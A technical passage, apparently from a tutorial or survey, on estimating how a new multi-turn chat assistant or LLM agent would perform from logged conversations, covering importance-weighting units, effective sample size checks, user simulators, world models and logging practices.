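Dropping $B$ therefore adds no bias if the covariance is zero, as it would be for the way the assistant says goodbye after the problem is solved. Guo and colleagues estimate the covariance from the log to decide which ratios to drop. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) instead drops the ratios for states where the choice of action doesn't matter. With very uneven weights, though, the estimated covariance is noisy, so a value near zero is weak evidence that dropping a turn's ratio adds no bias.

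### When rewards arrive during the session

If users rate each reply as they go, the team can weight each rating by only the decisions that came before it. This is *per-decision* importance sampling:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} w_{i,1:t}\;r_{i,t}$$

When applied to whole turns, the prefix ratio weights each reward using only the turns up to that reward because, as Murphy notes, a reward doesn't depend on later turns. In the help-desk example, the rating of the first reply would keep an effective sample size (ESS) of 5,000, while the rating of the tenth would still have an ESS of only 10.

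Per-decision weighting can nevertheless increase the variance of the *total*. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, construct a two-step problem in which it has a variance of 0.245, compared with 0.12 for whole-session weights. Each term may vary less, but the variance of their sum also depends on their covariances. If a good first rating usually comes with a bad second one, their total hardly changes, and a shared weight multiplies that total. Separate weights stop the ratings from cancelling. Liu and colleagues prove that per-decision weighting can't do worse if sessions with large weights also tend to have large weighted rewards, which they expect when the new policy favours better actions.

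If the only reward is a rating at the end, all the terms before the last are zero and the formula reduces to $w_{1:T}\,r_T$, the ordinary estimator. A team could have a judge model score every turn, which would give per-decision weighting nonzero terms at earlier turns, but it would then estimate the sum of the judge's scores instead of the users' final rating.

When the rating comes at the end of the session, a summary of the conversation can help more. Suppose the chance of success depends only on the last act and on whether the assistant asked at least one question before it. The team can then replace the product with the ratio of the two assistants' probabilities of reaching that combination. At ten turns, the ESS is then 43% instead of 0.1%, because both assistants will almost certainly have asked a question by that point. Liu and colleagues show that this kind of averaging can't increase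 the variance when there is a single final outcome and the summary contains everything that links the weight to that outcome.

*Stationary* importance sampling uses a ratio based on the current state and action. In dialogue, the state is normally the full transcript, and the probability of reaching a transcript already includes every earlier ratio, so the stationary ratio equals the product of all the ratios so far. A method such as ENIGMA, which learns the stationary ratio with a network, can improve on that product only by treating some different transcripts as alike.

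### Treating each turn as a separate decision

A common shortcut avoids the product altogether. The team cuts each session into turns, treats the logged history as fixed context, and weights the session's final outcome by the ratio for one turn. With $N$ turns in the whole log, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{one}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} w_{i,t}\,r_i$$

The ESS at each turn stays at 50% however long the sessions are. But the estimate is of a different quantity, namely how sessions would end if the new assistant wrote one reply at a random point in an old conversation and the *old* assistant then carried on.

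*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, to train negotiating assistants. It is the expected return from giving reply $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi$. The shortcut averages $Q^{\pi_0}$ over histories from the old assistant and replies from the new one.

This can be far from the new assistant's own success rate. For example, suppose every session has two turns, and asking one question helps the user but asking two annoys them.

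| Acts in the session | Problem solved | Share of old sessions | Share of new sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 50% | 64% | 16% |
| One question and one answer | 70% | 32% | 48% |
| Two questions | 40% | 4% | 36% |

Both assistants solve 56% of problems, and the product of both ratios correctly gives 56% for the new assistant. The shortcut gives 60%, whichever turn it is applied to. Adding the two apparent gains of 4 points, as the local estimate does for tokens, would give 64%.

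The shortcut goes wrong at the second turn. There, the new assistant does 8 points better than the old one if the first reply was an answer, but 12 points worse if it was a question. Only 20% of the logged second turns follow a question, but 60% would if the new assistant had also given the first reply.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a new policy is better overall if its replies are at least as good as the old policy's in *every* state, judged by $Q^\pi$. The example doesn't contradict this, because the new assistant is worse after a question. Better replies on average over the logged histories don't guarantee an improvement, and the theorem doesn't show how large any improvement would be. Jiang and colleagues collect fresh conversations after each round of training, and note that estimating $Q^\pi$ from another policy's data would itself require an off-policy correction.

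Training on logged histories has the same weakness. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) write that developers often train a model only on the last turn of each stored conversation. The trained model then meets histories that it produced itself, a mismatch they call *covariate shift*. Their method trains on the model's own conversations, and its advantage over last-turn training was largest in long conversations. A language model played the user and GPT-4 judged the results, so this isn't direct evidence about human users. Their guarantee requires coverage of both the replies in a given history and the histories themselves, and the per-turn ratio deals only with the replies.

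The shortcut gives the right estimate if the team plans to change a single turn, for example by letting the new model write only the opening reply. The health-coaching study weighted its turns this way.

### What acts must capture over several turns

For a single reply, act-level weighting assumed that wording doesn't affect the outcome once the context and the act are fixed. Over several turns it needs more than that. If $W_{1:T}$ is the product of the act-level weights and $g_0$ is the old assistant's distribution of wordings, writing out the expectation gives

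$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W_{1:T}\,r]=\sum \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\;p_1(c_t\mid s_t)\;g_0(a_t\mid s_t,c_t)\Big]\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid s_T,a_T]$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, and the probability of $x_1$ does not depend on any earlier conversation. The sum over all possible sessions is the success rate of a mixed assistant. At each turn, this assistant chooses the act as the new assistant would after reading earlier replies in the old assistant's wording, then words its own reply as the old assistant would.

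Now replace every assistant reply in the history by its label, and call the result $h_t=(x_1,c_1,\dots,x_t)$. The mixed assistant has the same success rate as the new one if, given $h_t$ and the present act $c_t$, the wording of the replies so far doesn't change

- the user's next message, including whether there is one,
- the new assistant's later choices of act, or
- the final outcome.

Under these conditions, summing over the wording removes it from the formula. Any sequence of messages and acts has the same expected outcome for both assistants and the same probability, $\prod_t P(x_t\mid h_{t-1},c_{t-1})\,p_1(c_t\mid h_t)$. The old assistant's choices may depend on its wording, because its propensities cancel as long as the team computes them from the full text. As with a single reply, none of these conditions is necessary if both assistants share a frozen text generator and the team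 weights by the controller's recorded choices.

The condition on users can fail when the assistant refuses a request. Suppose 20% of users ask the assistant to edit an invoice that has already been sent, which neither assistant may do. The old assistant writes that it can't edit the invoice but can help issue a credit note. Of these users, 80% reply, and three quarters of those solve their problem. The new one writes "I can't help with that request", and only 10% reply. If three quarters of those also solve their problem, the success rate after a refusal falls from 60% to 7.5%.

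Both replies have the label "refuses" and both assistants always refuse, so the weight of that turn is 1. The log then continues with a conversation about credit notes that the new assistant would hardly ever have. Even if the two assistants behave identically everywhere else, the act-level estimate is 10.5 points too high, although the average weight and the ESS look perfect. Separate labels for refusals with and without an alternative would at least reveal that the log contains none without one.

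Smaller effects on users can accumulate. If the new wording makes an extra 5% of the remaining users leave at each turn, then after ten turns 40% of the users who would otherwise have stayed are gone. A test of a single turn could easily miss a 5% effect.

The condition on the new assistant's later choices is easier to overlook. Suppose the new assistant normally asks for the version, operating system and error code in one message, and then asks another question only 10% of the time. The old assistant asked only for the version. Given that logged history, the new assistant might ask again 60% of the time, so the weights would represent an assistant that asks far more questions than the new one does.

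### Evidence that earlier replies change later ones

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's earlier replies influence its final answer. They used 627 tasks, such as writing code or calling functions, and revealed each task's requirements over several messages. After each conversation, they replayed the same user messages with all of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer.

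Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, but scores rose by 0.223 on function calling and fell by 0.133 on code. Repeating the placeholder until it matched the original length had almost the same effect (0.068 against 0.069 in a subset of 264 conversations), so shorter histories weren't the explanation.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where spreading out the requirements had lowered the score. On average, 58% of the replacements within a conversation made no difference, 32% helped and 11% hurt. In 48% of the 157 conversations scored as either right or wrong, at least one replacement turned failure into success.

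That last figure probably overstates the influence of single replies. The researchers chose conversations that had failed and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have succeeded on a rerun by luck. When they repeated 60 of the strongest replacements twice more, only 43 had an effect in the same direction all three times.

The experiment shows that later behaviour can depend on what the model wrote earlier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Replacing a message with "Acknowledged" removes the question or answer, so the dialogue act changes too. The user's messages also stayed fixed, so the experiment leaves out any effect on what users would have written.

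A dialogue team could adapt the replay to test the condition on later choices without users. It would rewrite the old assistant's replies in logged sessions in the new one's style, keeping their acts the same, and then sample the new assistant's next reply. If the new assistant asks a question 60% of the time after the original text and 35% after the rewritten text, the condition fails. Testing the condition on users' messages requires a log that contains different wordings of the same act. Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting more varied data by randomly prompting the model for different tones, reply lengths and emoji use. If the team randomises these features independently of the act, it can compare users' next messages directly.

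### Turn-level ratios in agent training

Developers of language-model agents have also switched from tokens to turns as the action unit, but for training. Their usual baseline is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which clips the importance ratios in each update and uses a critic to estimate whether an action turned out better than expected.

Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. Each conversation had at most three turns. They identified the turns using the mask that training software already stores, which has a 1 for every token the model wrote and a 0 for every token of retrieved text. Each unbroken run of 1s is a turn.

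When the turn is the action unit, all its tokens share one length-normalised ratio, which the update clips to between 0.8 and 1.2. For a turn of 200 tokens, a ratio of 1.2 corresponds to token ratios whose product is about $7\times10^{15}$. The two policies can therefore differ greatly in how often they would write the same turn, even when the ratio is within the clipping range.

Training collapsed with per-token ratios. The share of valid searches fell sharply around steps 250 to 300, and the updates became extremely large. Turn-level ratios reduced the size of the updates by several orders of magnitude, but performance still occasionally dropped sharply. The model learned faster with turn-level ratios than with one ratio for the entire conversation, and it reached a higher final success rate.

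To remove the remaining drops, the researchers shrank each update according to how much the clipped tokens would have contributed to it. On five medical benchmarks, turn-level PPO with this addition averaged 53.9%, compared with 46.1% for the best checkpoint of ordinary PPO. But GRPO with the same addition and *per-token* ratios averaged 55.3%, so the choice of unit can't account for all of the improvement.

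*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the full product of the token ratios within a turn, which is a true utterance weight, and clips it to the same range of 0.8 to 1.2. This is much stricter, since about 91% of replies in the earlier calculation with 200 tokens and $s=0.1$ would have a weight outside that range. Turn-PPO did clip far more than PPO with per-token ratios. The table gives average rewards in a simulated web shop and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

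| Task | Model | PPO with per-token ratios | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Web shop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Web shop | Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The gains are small in the web shop and larger in Sokoban. But *Turn-PPO* also trains the critic on whole turns, and the paper attributes the improvement mainly to the critic's better estimates. It doesn't test the new ratio with the old critic, so these results don't show how much the ratio contributed.

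Neither method multiplies ratios across turns. Like the one-turn shortcut, each corrects for the choice of one reply but leaves the history as the earlier version of the model produced it. As with the ratios for single replies, this can work in training and still give a poor estimate when evaluating from a fixed log.

Only tokens that the assistant wrote belong in the importance ratio. A language model gives a probability to every token in a transcript, including those in the user's messages and search results. The real user's behaviour is the same under both models, so it should not affect the ratio. But the two models predict the user's words differently, so these probabilities won't cancel if the ratio covers the whole transcript.

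The failed search run also shows a source of variance that a team can remove from future logs. Most of the clipped tokens in the researchers' examples were formatting symbols that users never see, such as the angle brackets around a search query. If the software inserts these symbols instead of letting the model write them, their ratio is exactly 1 at every turn.

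## Choosing the unit for a given log, and what to do when none works

No action unit suits every log. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and also found no consistent winner. Even the most reliable estimator came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the conditions. The paper therefore provides a decision tree for choosing an estimator based on the number of steps, the difference between the policies, the amount of data and whether the logging policy is known.

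None of their environments involved language, but one result suggests what to check first in a dialogue log. Longer episodes made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a larger difference between the policies at each step made them about 100 times less accurate, even though both changes raised the overall mismatch by the same amount. So it makes sense to look at what changed between the two assistants before looking at the number of turns.

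### How much data the decision needs

Before computing any weights, the team should settle on the smallest difference in success rate that would change its decision, $\delta$. To detect a difference of that size four times out of five with the usual 5% significance test, the standard error has to be below about $\delta/2.8$. A success rate from $N$ live sessions has a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt N$, so the log needs an effective sample size of about

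$$\text{ESS}\ge\frac{2}{\delta^2}$$

That is 800 for a difference of 5 percentage points and 5,000 for a difference of 2. The rule is rough because it treats the old assistant's success rate as known and, like the ESS itself, does not account for how outcomes relate to weights.

With 10,000 sessions, a team looking for a 5-point difference needs at least 8% of its log to remain usable after weighting. For utterance weights with normally distributed log-ratios, the usable share is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the variance of the log-weights, so $v$ must be below about 2.5. The two policies' probabilities for each token can then typically differ by about 11% in a 200-token reply and 22% in a 50-token reply. Detecting a 2-point difference lowers the 200-token limit to about 6%.

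Each additional turn also reduces the usable part of the log. If each turn halves it, as in the help-desk example, 10,000 sessions are enough to detect a 5-point difference over three turns, but a 2-point difference over only one turn.

Bias also needs a limit, because a bias as large as $\delta$ could make two equally good assistants look different. The procedure below allows a bias of up to half of $\delta$. This limit is a convention, and a cautious team might choose a smaller one.

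### The procedure

| What changed | Action unit | Checks it must pass | Result that should stop the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the act selector | The act that the controller chose | Same text generator, prompt and sampling settings; average weight near 1; ESS of at least $2/\delta^2$ | The old controller always took its top choice, or the generator changed as well |
| A small update to the model or prompt, with propensities recorded | Whole utterance | Weights of 1 when the old model is its own target; average weight near 1; ESS of at least $2/\delta^2$ | The old model fails against itself. If only the ESS is too low, try acts |
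| A small update, with propensities missing or the ESS too low | Dialogue act, with an outcome model for wording | Calibrated act propensities; average weight near 1; ESS of at least $2/\delta^2$; remaining wording bias below $\delta/2$ | Splitting an act by wording moves the estimate by more than $\delta/2$ |
| A new model | Dialogue act, with labels for new styles and for correctness | The same checks, and every common style of the new model occurs in the log | Styles missing from the log could shift the success rate by more than $\delta/2$ |

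If only the act selector changed, reply length doesn't matter. In that case, a classifier can also estimate missing propensities, as long as the old controller's choices varied.

The team needs to measure whether an update is small. When Landesberg and Narayan changed only the system prompt, less than 1% of their log remained usable. If the old model is no longer available and nobody stored its token probabilities, the team can't compute utterance weights and has to use acts. For two checkpoints a few updates apart, the local per-token estimate is another option if its bias bound is below $\delta/2$.

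With a new model, the decision usually depends on the wording check. Suppose the help-desk team wants to detect a 5-point difference and can therefore tolerate a bias of up to 2.5 points. Questions make up 60% of the new assistant's replies, so the success rates of the new and old questions can differ by at most about 4 points. In the running example they differ by 10 points, so the team should stop.

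For sessions with several turns, the ESS check applies to the product of the weights over all turns. If the product fails but the individual turns pass, the team can still use the log to estimate what would happen if the new assistant wrote one reply in an old conversation. If the team needs a different estimate, it needs one of the alternatives to weighting described below.

The team should fix these limits and run the weight checks before it sees the new assistant's estimated success rate. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept a poor ESS when the estimate is high. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) give an example of such limits in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. Their language model chooses drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis. At one hospital, they required the ESS to be at least 10 patients and at least 10%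 of the validation sample at every time point. They also required that no patient carry more than 10% of the total weight and that no ratio need clipping. None of these checks used the patients' outcomes.

To pass the checks, they mixed the model's policy with the clinicians' policy, keeping as much of the model's as the checks allowed. This moves the target towards the logging policy, as length normalisation does, but the mixture is still a usable policy. The estimated gain over the clinicians was 0.058 on a scale from −1 (death) to 1 (survival), with a 95% interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

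Their main experiment had no such rule. It covered 500 patients with about ten decisions each, and the effective sample size was 1.9 patients. The doubly robust estimate still showed a gain of 0.214, with an interval from 0.091 to 0.300. With so few usable patients, this estimate must depend largely on the outcome model, and the interval leaves out that model's uncertainty. The same estimator gave a random policy a value of −1.5, which is impossible on this scale.

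### Acts or utterances: a break-even calculation

When a log passes the weight checks for both acts and utterances, the choice is between bias and variance. In one turn of the help-desk example, with 200-token replies, the true success rate is 56% and the act-level estimate averages 62%, a bias of 6 percentage points.

For the ordinary estimator, the variance depends on the average of the squared weight times the outcome. With act-level weights of 3 and 0.5, this is

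$$0.2\times 9\times 0.7+0.8\times 0.25\times 0.5=1.36$$

so the mean squared error with $n$ sessions is

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{act}}=0.06^2+\frac{1.36-0.62^2}{n}=0.0036+\frac{0.976}{n}$$

Utterance weights multiply each act-level weight by the ratio of the two models' wording probabilities. If the typical difference is 10% per token, the average square of this ratio within an act is $e^{200\times0.01}=e^2\approx7.4$. The estimate has no bias, and

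$$\text{MSE}_{\text{utt}}=\frac{1.36\,e^2-0.56^2}{n}=\frac{9.74}{n}$$

The two errors are equal at $n=(9.74-0.976)/0.0036\approx2{,}400$ sessions. With a difference of 20% per token, the factor is $e^8\approx2{,}981$ and the errors are equal at about 1.1 million sessions. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

| Sessions | Acts | Utterances, 10% per token | Utterances, 20% per token |
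|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 9.9 | over 100 |
| 2,400 | 6.3 | 6.4 | over 100 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 64 |
| 100,000 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 1,100,000 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 6.1 |

The calculation assumes that the squared wording ratio and success are uncorrelated within an act. This can't be quite right here, because the new assistant prefers wordings that work less well. If the success rate of questions falls steadily as the log-ratio rises, the sessions with the largest weights fail more often, and the break-even points drop to about 1,700 and 830,000. Self-normalisation has a larger effect, lowering the break-even points to about 830 and 380,000 under the original assumption.

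The size of the bias matters even more, because the break-even point is inversely proportional to its square. If the wording bias were 2 points instead of 6, utterance weights would need about nine times as many sessions to catch up. A team that knows only that the bias is between 2 and 6 points therefore can't estimate the break-even point precisely.

Even past the break-even point, an estimate can be too imprecise to be useful. At 2,400 sessions, the typical error with either unit is more than 6 points, while the new assistant's true gain is 2 points. By the ESS rule, detecting that gain with utterance weights would take about 74,000 sessions with a 10% difference per token, and about 30 million with a 20% difference. A live A/B test would need about 9,700 users for each assistant.

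### What the alternatives assume

If no unit passes, the team has to get the missing outcomes from another source. The alternatives differ mainly in what they substitute for the user's reaction to the new assistant.

| Alternative | Source of the outcomes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh replies scored by a calibrated judge | A model's prediction for each reply | The calibration also holds for the new assistant's replies |
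| User simulator | Conversations with a simulated user | Simulated users react to the new assistant as real ones would |
| Learned world model | Predicted observations and rewards | The predictions hold for actions that are rare in the log |
| Small randomised trial combined with the log | Real users in the trial | The users and their requests resemble those after deployment |

Fresh replies did well in Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, but the outcomes there were another model's scores. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) checked a similar method against live A/B tests of a conversational assistant. They had each candidate reply to the same 4,832 test cases and scored the replies with a classifier trained on logs to predict whether a user would return within six hours. A regression fitted to earlier A/B tests then predicted the change in engagement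 from the difference in scores and three other features known before the test, including whether the candidate belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the control.

They froze the regression and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. F1 combines the share of predicted effects that the live test confirmed with the share of effects found in the live test that the method had predicted.

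| Comparisons | Number | F1, classifier alone | F1, with regression | Wrong direction, classifier alone | Wrong direction, with regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 | 0 |
| Different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% | 31 | 0 |
| Same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from comparisons between tiers, where the classifier alone got the direction wrong almost every time. An analysis of an earlier batch of experiments traced the correction to the tier feature. For assistants in the same tier, the regression added 3.7 points (0 to 11.1 when the researchers resampled experiments), and live tests confirmed 25 of the 42 effects the method predicted. Li and colleagues recommend the method for deciding which candidates to test first, but still base launch decisions on live experiments. They note that they assembled the results after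 the outcomes were known and hadn't planned the split by tier.

A team evaluating its first new model would have no earlier A/B tests for fitting such a regression. A judge calibrated only on logged outcomes might be inaccurate on the new model, as the classifier was across tiers.

### User simulators

Scoring one fresh reply leaves out the rest of the conversation, so Li and colleagues also had a simulated user continue it. In six experiments, F1 rose from 68.2% without simulated turns to 81.9% with three, then fell to 76.2% with eight. In a broader set of 11 experiments, the gain from three turns was 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7, so the benefit is uncertain.

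Simulators can also fail while appearing to work. Developers often have a language model label each complete logged conversation, for example as "frustrated user" or "made a purchase", and then train the simulator to write the user's messages given the label. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Controllable User Simulation* that such labels carry information about the old assistant's later behaviour into the simulation.

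In their example, an assistant recommends one of two items. Users buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant that always recommends the first item would lead to a purchase 80% of the time. The simulation gives 50%, because the evaluator draws the labels in their logged proportions and the label already determines whether the user buys.

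Simulating the old assistant and comparing the result with the log would not reveal the problem, since 50% is correct for the old assistant. The team would need to test the simulator on at least one other assistant with a known success rate.

Importance weights could in principle correct the simulated conversations, but they bring back the original problem of high variance. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the weight for each user message has a variance of at least $\eta$, the variance over $T$ turns is at least $(1+\eta)^T-1$. With $\eta=0.1$ and 20 turns, the variance is at least 5.7.

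Three methods have been proposed for training a simulator without this bias. The first limits the simulator's labels to what was fixed before the conversation, such as the user's goal or patience. The second updates the user's mood at every turn from the conversation so far, and the third gives the simulator information about the assistant it is talking to. The first two prevent the labels from revealing what happens later in the conversation, but the simulator still has to predict how users would react to replies unlike any in its training data.

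### Learned world models for agents

When an agent acts on software instead of talking to a person, a model of the environment, or world model, can replace the simulator. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* trains one on logged episodes from question answering, a science game, household tasks and a web shop. The agent chooses an action, the world model generates a numerical representation of what the agent would see next, and the two alternate until the episode ends. The estimate is the average predicted reward.

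The two policies in each test differed greatly, with log-ratios for whole episodes as large as 35, a factor of about $10^{15}$. Over six tests, the rank correlation between estimated and true values averaged 0.82, compared with 0.48 for self-normalised importance weighting and −0.61 for the ordinary estimator.

But five of the six tests ranked only five versions of a single agent, which took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random. This is probably much easier than ranking two competent agents. A correlation estimated from five points is also imprecise, and for one of the household agents the 95% interval runs from −0.91 to 1. The paper notes that it tests rankings and not the accuracy of the values. A team that wants to know whether a new agent is 2 points better would learn little from such a ranking.

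The method also requires a small adapter that feeds the generated observations into the new model's embedding space. The team therefore needs access to the model's internals, which hosted models usually don't provide.

### A small trial combined with the log

Only real users provide outcomes that don't depend on a model of user behavior. They are essential when the users in the log chose which model to use. Someone who likes short summaries may choose a model known for brevity and also rate its summaries highly. If the log doesn't record this preference, importance weights can't correct for it.

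Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine such a log with a small experiment that assigns models at random. They also replay each model on stored contexts to see what it would write. If $r^*(x,m)$ is the average outcome in the experiment for output $m$ in context $x$, the value of model $a$ in that context is

$$q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim a(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,m)\big]$$

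Random assignment keeps $r^*$ from mixing the quality of an output with the kind of user who chose the model. Replaying shows which outputs each model would produce. Together they determine the value, and the log only makes the estimate of $r^*$ more precise.

The proof requires the experiment to include every model under evaluation and to cover the outputs they would write. It also requires that the model affect the outcome only through its output and that each interaction be a single round. In a longer conversation, the user's hidden preferences influence later messages and, through them, the later replies, so the proof no longer holds.

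They built artificial logs and experiments from a summarisation benchmark of theirs, which has 48 news articles, 20 models and scores from a judge model. The next table gives the error in a model's estimated value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 20,000 logged records, averaged over experiments with 100, 200 and 800 records.

| How the outcome model uses the data | Predictions alone | Doubly robust |
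|---|---|---|
| Outcomes from the log only | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Outcomes from both, pooled | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| Text features from the log, outcomes from the experiment | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| Outcomes from the experiment only | 0.084 | 0.161 |

The log was most useful for learning which features of a summary matter, with the outcomes taken from the experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis tested six methods, and this combination was the worst at recommending a model for each article, so the best method depends on the question. The doubly robust correction usually made the results worse. With 20 models and 100 randomised records, each model has about five records, and each of those records gets a weight of 20.

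The log improved recommendations only when randomised data were extremely scarce. With 2,000 logged records and 20 randomised ones, the recommended models scored on average 0.0170 below the best available when the method used only the randomised records, and 0.0128 below when it also used the log. With 200 randomised records, the method did slightly better without the log, with an average shortfall of 0.0121 against 0.0128.

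A dialogue team could also use a trial to correct an act-level estimate for changes in wording. If it shows 1,000 users the old help-desk questions and another 1,000 the new ones, the correction has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. But giving all 2,000 users the new assistant would measure its success rate directly, with a standard error of 1.1 points. The correction is worthwhile mainly if the team can reuse it, for example to evaluate several act selectors that share the new wording.

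### Logging for the next evaluation

A team can make its next evaluation much easier by recording more and by adding a little randomness. For each turn, the log should contain

- the exact input, with the prompt version and any retrieved text or tool results, so that a new model can be replayed on it,
- the tokens of the reply and of any hidden reasoning, with their probabilities after temperature and truncation,
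- the sampling settings and the model version,
- the chosen act and the probabilities of all the acts, and
- how the session came to this model, whether through a router, a random draw or the user's choice, with the probability if there is one.

Recorded probabilities are of little use if they are all 0 or 1. Suppose the help-desk assistant always asks a question first and succeeds 70% of the time, but would succeed only 50% of the time if it answered straight away. If the team makes it answer straight away in a random 10% of sessions, the overall success rate falls by 2 points. A log of 10,000 sessions then contains about 1,000 direct answers, enough to measure their success rate with a standard error of 1.6 points, and no weight can exceed 10. The random choice should exclude acts that could harm users.

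In long sessions, randomising at every turn would still produce a long product of ratios. The team can instead draw one strategy at random at the start of each session, such as "ask until the problem is clear" or "answer first and ask only if that fails". Each strategy is then an option that lasts the whole session, so the weight is a single ratio.

Act probabilities are easiest to record if the model outputs each act explicitly. Pei and colleagues had their language model express each treatment as two digits from 0 to 4, one for the drug dose and one for the fluid dose. They restricted the model's choice at each position to the five valid digits and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. The exact probability of each of the 25 combinations is then the probability of the first digit times the probability of the second given the first. A separate model wrote the explanation afterward,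 so its wording couldn't influence the treatment.

A dialogue assistant could do the same by choosing a one-token code for asking, answering or refusing before a separate generator writes the reply. Computing a new selector's propensities for 10,000 logged turns would then take 10,000 short passes through the model instead of 200,000 sampled replies.

The log must contain the probability of the final choice, which may differ from the model's first proposal. Pei and colleagues draw eight treatments from the language model and use the one that a second network ranks highest. If $F(a)$ is the model's total probability for treatments ranked no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ is the total for those ranked below it, the probability of ending up with $a$ is

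$$\pi(a)=F(a)^8-F^-(a)^8$$

Suppose the help-desk model proposes a question 20% of the time and an answer 80% of the time, and the ranking prefers questions. With eight draws, the probability that the assistant asks a question is $1-0.8^8$, or 83%. If the log recorded 20% instead, the weight of every question would be about four times too large.
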